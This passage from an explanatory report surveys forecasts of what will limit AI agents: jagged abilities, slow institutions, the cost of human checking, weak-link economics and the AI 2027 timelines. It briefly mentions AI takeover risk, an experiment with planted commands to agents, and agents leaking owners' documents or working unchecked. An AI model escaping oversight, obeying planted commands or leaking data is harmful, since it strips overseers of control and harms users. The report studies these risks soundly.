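Utah's method would be hard to apply to a whole market, though, because officials negotiate each agreement separately, with its own drug list, pass marks and reports. At one point they were asking the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. The method also works best when a tool makes many similar decisions that an expert can check. Reviewing a hundred acne prescriptions gives an expert some idea of how good the next hundred will be. A general-purpose agent's jobs vary, so reviewing a hundred of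 them is a much weaker guide to its later work.

The EU could still follow Utah's order. A company using AI to screen job applicants could start with a person deciding every case, and reduce that review only after showing how often the person and the system disagree and which of them was right. As the law stands, the duties begin in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, companies will have to work from the wording of Article 14, unless lawmakers postpone the duties again.

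## Forecasts of what will limit agents next

The EU's human oversight requirements are due to take effect in December 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably also arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Other forecasters expect agents to be held back for longer, but disagree about whether the cause will be a weakness in the models, slow institutions or the cost of checking agents' work.

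### Abilities that arrive in jumps

Ethan Mollick's essay *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, December 2025) describes AI ability as jagged, meaning that a model can be superb at one task and poor at another that looks no harder. A single weakness can keep AI out of a whole job. Laboratories then concentrate on that weakness, as Hughes's inventors did, and fixing it makes many uses possible at once. In Mollick's example, slide decks, models could already research and summarise a topic, but they had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were a little dull. Once Google had an image generator that could draw legible text, its software could produce each slide as a picture.

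Mollick asked whether memory, real-time learning and action in the physical world might be the next bottlenecks, and because these were questions, they are hard to score as predictions. Of the three, memory has improved most clearly since then, as the simulated vending businesses show. But the agents running those businesses rely on notes, and models still do not learn permanently from what they do, which is the weakness Mollick meant.

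He did not think that better models would remove every bottleneck. Even if AI finds ten times as many promising drugs, clinical trials still have to recruit, dose and monitor patients. In another of his examples, researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. This took two days instead of about 12 work-years. The model could not email the original researchers for unpublished data, so a person still had to handle a few cases. Agents can now send such emails, but the researchers may not reply.

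To test whether abilities really arrive in jumps, someone has to measure how uneven they are. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper, propose a way to do it. They first express each of a model's scores relative to people:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

They limit z to between −3 and 3, so that one extreme result can't dominate. The *jaggedness index* is the standard deviation of the z-scores across all *N* tasks, where z̄ is their average:

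J = √( (1/N) × Σ(z − z̄)² )

A model that is equally far ahead of people at everything scores 0 on the index. In their illustration, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was 2.29 above the average in mathematics and 0.47 above it in visual puzzles, which lowered the index to 0.91. The weaker ability improved more, as Mollick would expect, but two tasks are far too few to show a pattern.

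The limit of 3 could also hide a growing gap. Suppose a model is 10 standard deviations above people at writing code and equal to them at judging designs. The index counts the 10 as a 3, which gives a result of 1.5. If the next model scores 20 on code and 1 on designs, the index falls to 1.0, although the real gap has grown from 10 to 19.

If Mollick is right, individual abilities should stay flat for a while and then rise sharply once laboratories work on them. Steady growth in an overall score, such as METR's time horizons, doesn't refute this, because an average of many sudden jumps can look smooth. On his account, laboratories work on whatever stops people from using their products, so they will work on a weak safety check only if customers refuse to go ahead without a better one.

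### Institutions that change slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the reliability study of agents, predicted slower change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, but reject treating it like a separate species. According to Prospect, they expect AI to take decades to transform most fields, because inventing a model, building a useful product and getting people to adopt it are separate steps. Safety slows the later steps. Hospital tools for predicting conditions such as sepsis have often failed in real use, and self-driving cars took longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road. A later essay in the institute's series, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, adds that companies have to change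 how they work and deal with regulation.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety to limit deployment where errors have serious consequences. Utah's prescribing pilots fit this well, but OpenClaw doesn't, since hobbyists installed it within months despite its security flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that installing an agent is a long way from transforming an industry, but slow economic change gives little protection against harms such as a personal agent leaking its owner's tax documents. For misuse, they rely on a separate argument about resilience, which means spreading defences across society instead of depending on one chokepoint. They acknowledge that many readers accept their economic argument but remain unconvinced about safety.

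A forecast measured in decades is hard to test after twenty months. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July conference talk, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. This admission is useful, but it leaves the framework without a firm prediction about the case that worries people most. He also made the bolder claim that no milestone inside a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. That could still be true after AI can do its own research, but it would look wrong if hospitals and banks handed important decisions to new models within months, without long trials.

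By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, were calling advanced AI transformative and announcing a non-profit to study its bottlenecks, including the prospects of recursive self-improvement. They still expect how fast people and organisations change to limit society's transformation more than model progress does.

### When checking costs too much

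Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the scarce resource to be people's capacity to check agents' work. Their simplified model goes through these steps:

1. Give each task a difficulty *i* between 0 and 1. The cost of having an agent do it is c_A = i/K, where *K* combines computing power and recorded knowledge. As *K* grows, the cost falls.
2. The cost of having a person check the result is c_H = w × t/S. Here *w* is the expert's wage, *t* is how long an error takes to reveal itself, and *S* is the expert's experience.
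3. A company uses an agent when c_A is less than *w*. It can afford to check the work when c_H is less than *B*, the most it will pay for a check.
4. If both conditions hold, the company can automate the task safely. If only the first holds, it still saves money by using the agent, and the work goes out unchecked.
5. The harm from unchecked work is X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L. *L* is the amount of work agents do, *s* is the share that people can afford to check, and *τ* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well agents follow people's intentions.

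Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour, an error takes two hours to become apparent, and experience, *S*, is 4. The check costs $50, so a company with a limit of $60 will pay for it. If *S* falls to 3, the check costs about $67 and the company drops it, even though the agent is no worse.

Catalini and colleagues expect workers' experience to decline because people gain it by doing routine work, which companies are giving to agents. They cite research that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Experts also speed up their own replacement because their corrections can become training data.

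Under the last equation, harm could grow faster than the number of jobs. If agents do 1,000 jobs, people can check 60% of them and *τ* is 0.9, the harmful part is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40 jobs. If agents that are just as well aligned do 10,000 jobs and people can check only 40%, the harmful part is 600 jobs, or 15 times as many.

Catalini and colleagues define checking in a way that weakens their model. Once software can carry out a check, such as running a test, they count it as part of doing the work. Human verification is therefore bound to look scarce, because whatever machines learn to check no longer counts as verification. Catalini and colleagues reasonably answer that an AI checker can share the blind spots of the AI it checks. But software did far better than people in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, so a human check isn't always better.

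The model also assumes that unchecked work adds nothing useful to output. Much of that work is probably correct, and correct code is useful even if no one has reviewed it. Skipping checks would then be more profitable than the model implies, which strengthens the prediction that companies will skip them.

To test the forecast, a company would need to track how much work goes unchecked and how often that work later causes harm. The falling share of reverted changes to Claude Code is some evidence against the forecast, but the forecast is mainly about errors that take much longer to show. Catalini and colleagues also expected AI to transform the global economy within 12 to 24 months, or by February 2028 at the latest.

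### The tasks left over

Economists who study weak links start from jobs in which every part is necessary. Suppose a product needs two tasks, done at levels *a* and *b*, and

output = 2/(1/a + 1/b)

If both tasks start at 1, output is 1. Making the first task 100 times better raises output to 2/(0.01 + 1) ≈ 1.98. No improvement to the first task alone can raise output above 2, the same limit Amdahl's law gives for a job whose time is split evenly between two parts. To get ten times the output with the first task (*a*) at 100, the second task would also have to become about 5.3 times better.

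Catalini and colleagues review this work. They report that the economist Charles Jones thinks explosive growth is possible if AI automates most tasks, including research, but that the result depends on which weak links remain. Jones and Christopher Tonetti found that growth becomes explosive only when no weak link is left. Pascual Restrepo models an economy where AI eventually does every task that could hold growth back, so growth depends on computing power. Daron Acemoglu expects far less growth, though his ten-year forecast can't be checked until the 2030s. He estimates that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over that period, and he expects less than 0.53% because many tasks have no clear measure of success.

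Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply a stricter version, the *O-ring* model, to automation. The model, named after the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, multiplies the quality of each task to get the total quality. Ten tasks done at 90% quality therefore give 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If machines do nine of them perfectly, the total rises to 90%, and all the remaining loss comes from the one human task. The worker can also give that task more attention, and raising its quality to 99% would raise the total to 99%.

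That is encouraging for surgeons or designers but less so for people who supervise agents, because extra attention does little to help someone watch for rare failures.

In a separate paper, summarised by Econlib, Gans argues that larger models make fewer errors on average but still fail in surprising places. Users meet these failures more often than they would expect from the average. For example, if a model's knowledge has one gap of width 1 and another of width 9, the average width is 5. But a question that lands at random in one of the gaps has a 90% chance of landing in the wider one, so the gaps users meet have an average width of 8.2. Companies therefore have to keep paying for oversight and tests in their own field. Gans's argument would no longer hold if surprise failures became so rare that companies could safely stop paying for these.

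Both formulas assume that the remaining task can't be skipped, just as a carmaker can't sell cars without wheels, however fast it makes the engines. But a software company can sell code that nobody has checked, so checking limits output only if a law, a customer or the company itself requires it. Without such a requirement, the errors reach users, which is what Catalini and colleagues predict.

### Competition and faster AI research

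*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario with two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". In it, a leading company has rivals three to nine months behind. If such a company needed a year to make its oversight adequate, it would lose its lead by waiting. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, therefore thinks safety will hold AI back only if somebody slows development on purpose. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their median estimates were later.

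The AI 2027 scenario is easier to grade than its rivals because its predictions are dated. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. A critic at Second Thoughts noted that AI's acceleration of software research, which matters most to the scenario's argument, was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted.

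By November the same forecasters believed that this acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Their main evidence was an 11-week study of Anthropic by METR, described in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). On an index that combines many tests, the yearly improvement in Anthropic's models had risen from about 15 points to about 29 since October 2025. METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and guessed that AI was now responsible for about 80% of the increase. AI alone would then have raised the pace to

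1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7 times the earlier rate

Both inputs are uncertain. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the 1.9 figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, which would put AI's effect between about 1.1 and 2.5. METR concluded that growth in computing power did not explain the change, but the public report omits the evidence. Most of the tests also have clear goals and checkable answers, so the index may not measure the judgment that research needs.

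This surprised Lifland and colleagues, whose most aggressive forecast less than three months earlier had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. They now give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their simpler methods give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 for the automated researcher, and their main model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods depend on the same METR study or on Anthropic's reports about itself.

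The project's forecasts have also moved a lot. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a slight further change. The November forecast puts a more demanding milestone in 2027. Moves this large suggest that the next study could shift the date again, in either direction.

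Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align an automated researcher, and call for a pause or substantial slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also wants a pause and thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also lists many sceptics.

The 2027 forecast assumes that there won't be an agreed pause, so a pause wouldn't disprove it. The forecast would be wrong if 2027 ended with neither a pause nor an automated researcher. The claim about competition needs a different test, such as whether a leading laboratory holds back a much better model for six months while its rivals keep going. OpenAI's delay in the autumn was too short to settle the claim.

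### The same forecasts in four settings

The forecasts disagree least about software. Programmers can run code at once and usually undo a bad change, so agents should spread quickly. Catalini and colleagues would expect trouble mainly from faults that take a long time to appear, such as security holes. Researchers could test this by comparing the flaws found a year later in code reviewed by people and code reviewed only by software. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast allows for rapid adoption by programmers, since they expect the slow part to be reorganising the companies around them.

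**Medicine.** Mollick expects trials and regulators to become the bottleneck, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures in real hospitals to slow adoption further. In Catalini and colleagues' model, a clinic will spend more on checking the AI's work if it has to pay for mistakes that surface years later; otherwise, it has a reason to let the AI work unchecked. Lifland and colleagues predict what AI will be able to do, but a model that outperforms every doctor could still lack permission to prescribe. Utah's pilots will show whether regulators loosen their checks on schedule. If many states let AI handle serious illnesses by 2028, with doctors checking only a sample of cases, the forecast that adoption will take "decades" will look too slow.

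In finance, the main danger is that agents can earn profits long before their errors show. Catalini and colleagues imagine an AI-run fund that earns steady returns while building up a hidden risk, as the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management did before it collapsed. They also point to Zillow, whose pricing software overvalued houses until its home-buying business failed in 2021. Their model implies that unchecked agents should spread early in trading and lending unless investors or regulators make firms pay for more checks. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect regulation and the firms' own caution to prevent this. China's restrictions on OpenClaw at banks support their view, though a rule against one insecure product is weak evidence of how banks will treat better ones. The clearest evidence against their view would be large losses from agents whose decisions nobody had reviewed.

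**AI research.** Forecasts disagree most here, because a laboratory can use its own models without finding a customer or, in most cases, asking a regulator. Few of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe apply in that setting. The weak-link economists would look for whatever AI can't speed up, such as the computing power that experiments need or the judgment to choose good ones. Google DeepMind's October finding of no significant speed-up fits their view, and METR's estimate for Anthropic fits the AI Futures Project's. If METR repeated its study at several laboratories in 2027 and published the evidence on computing power this time, it would be much easier to tell whether Anthropic was an exception.
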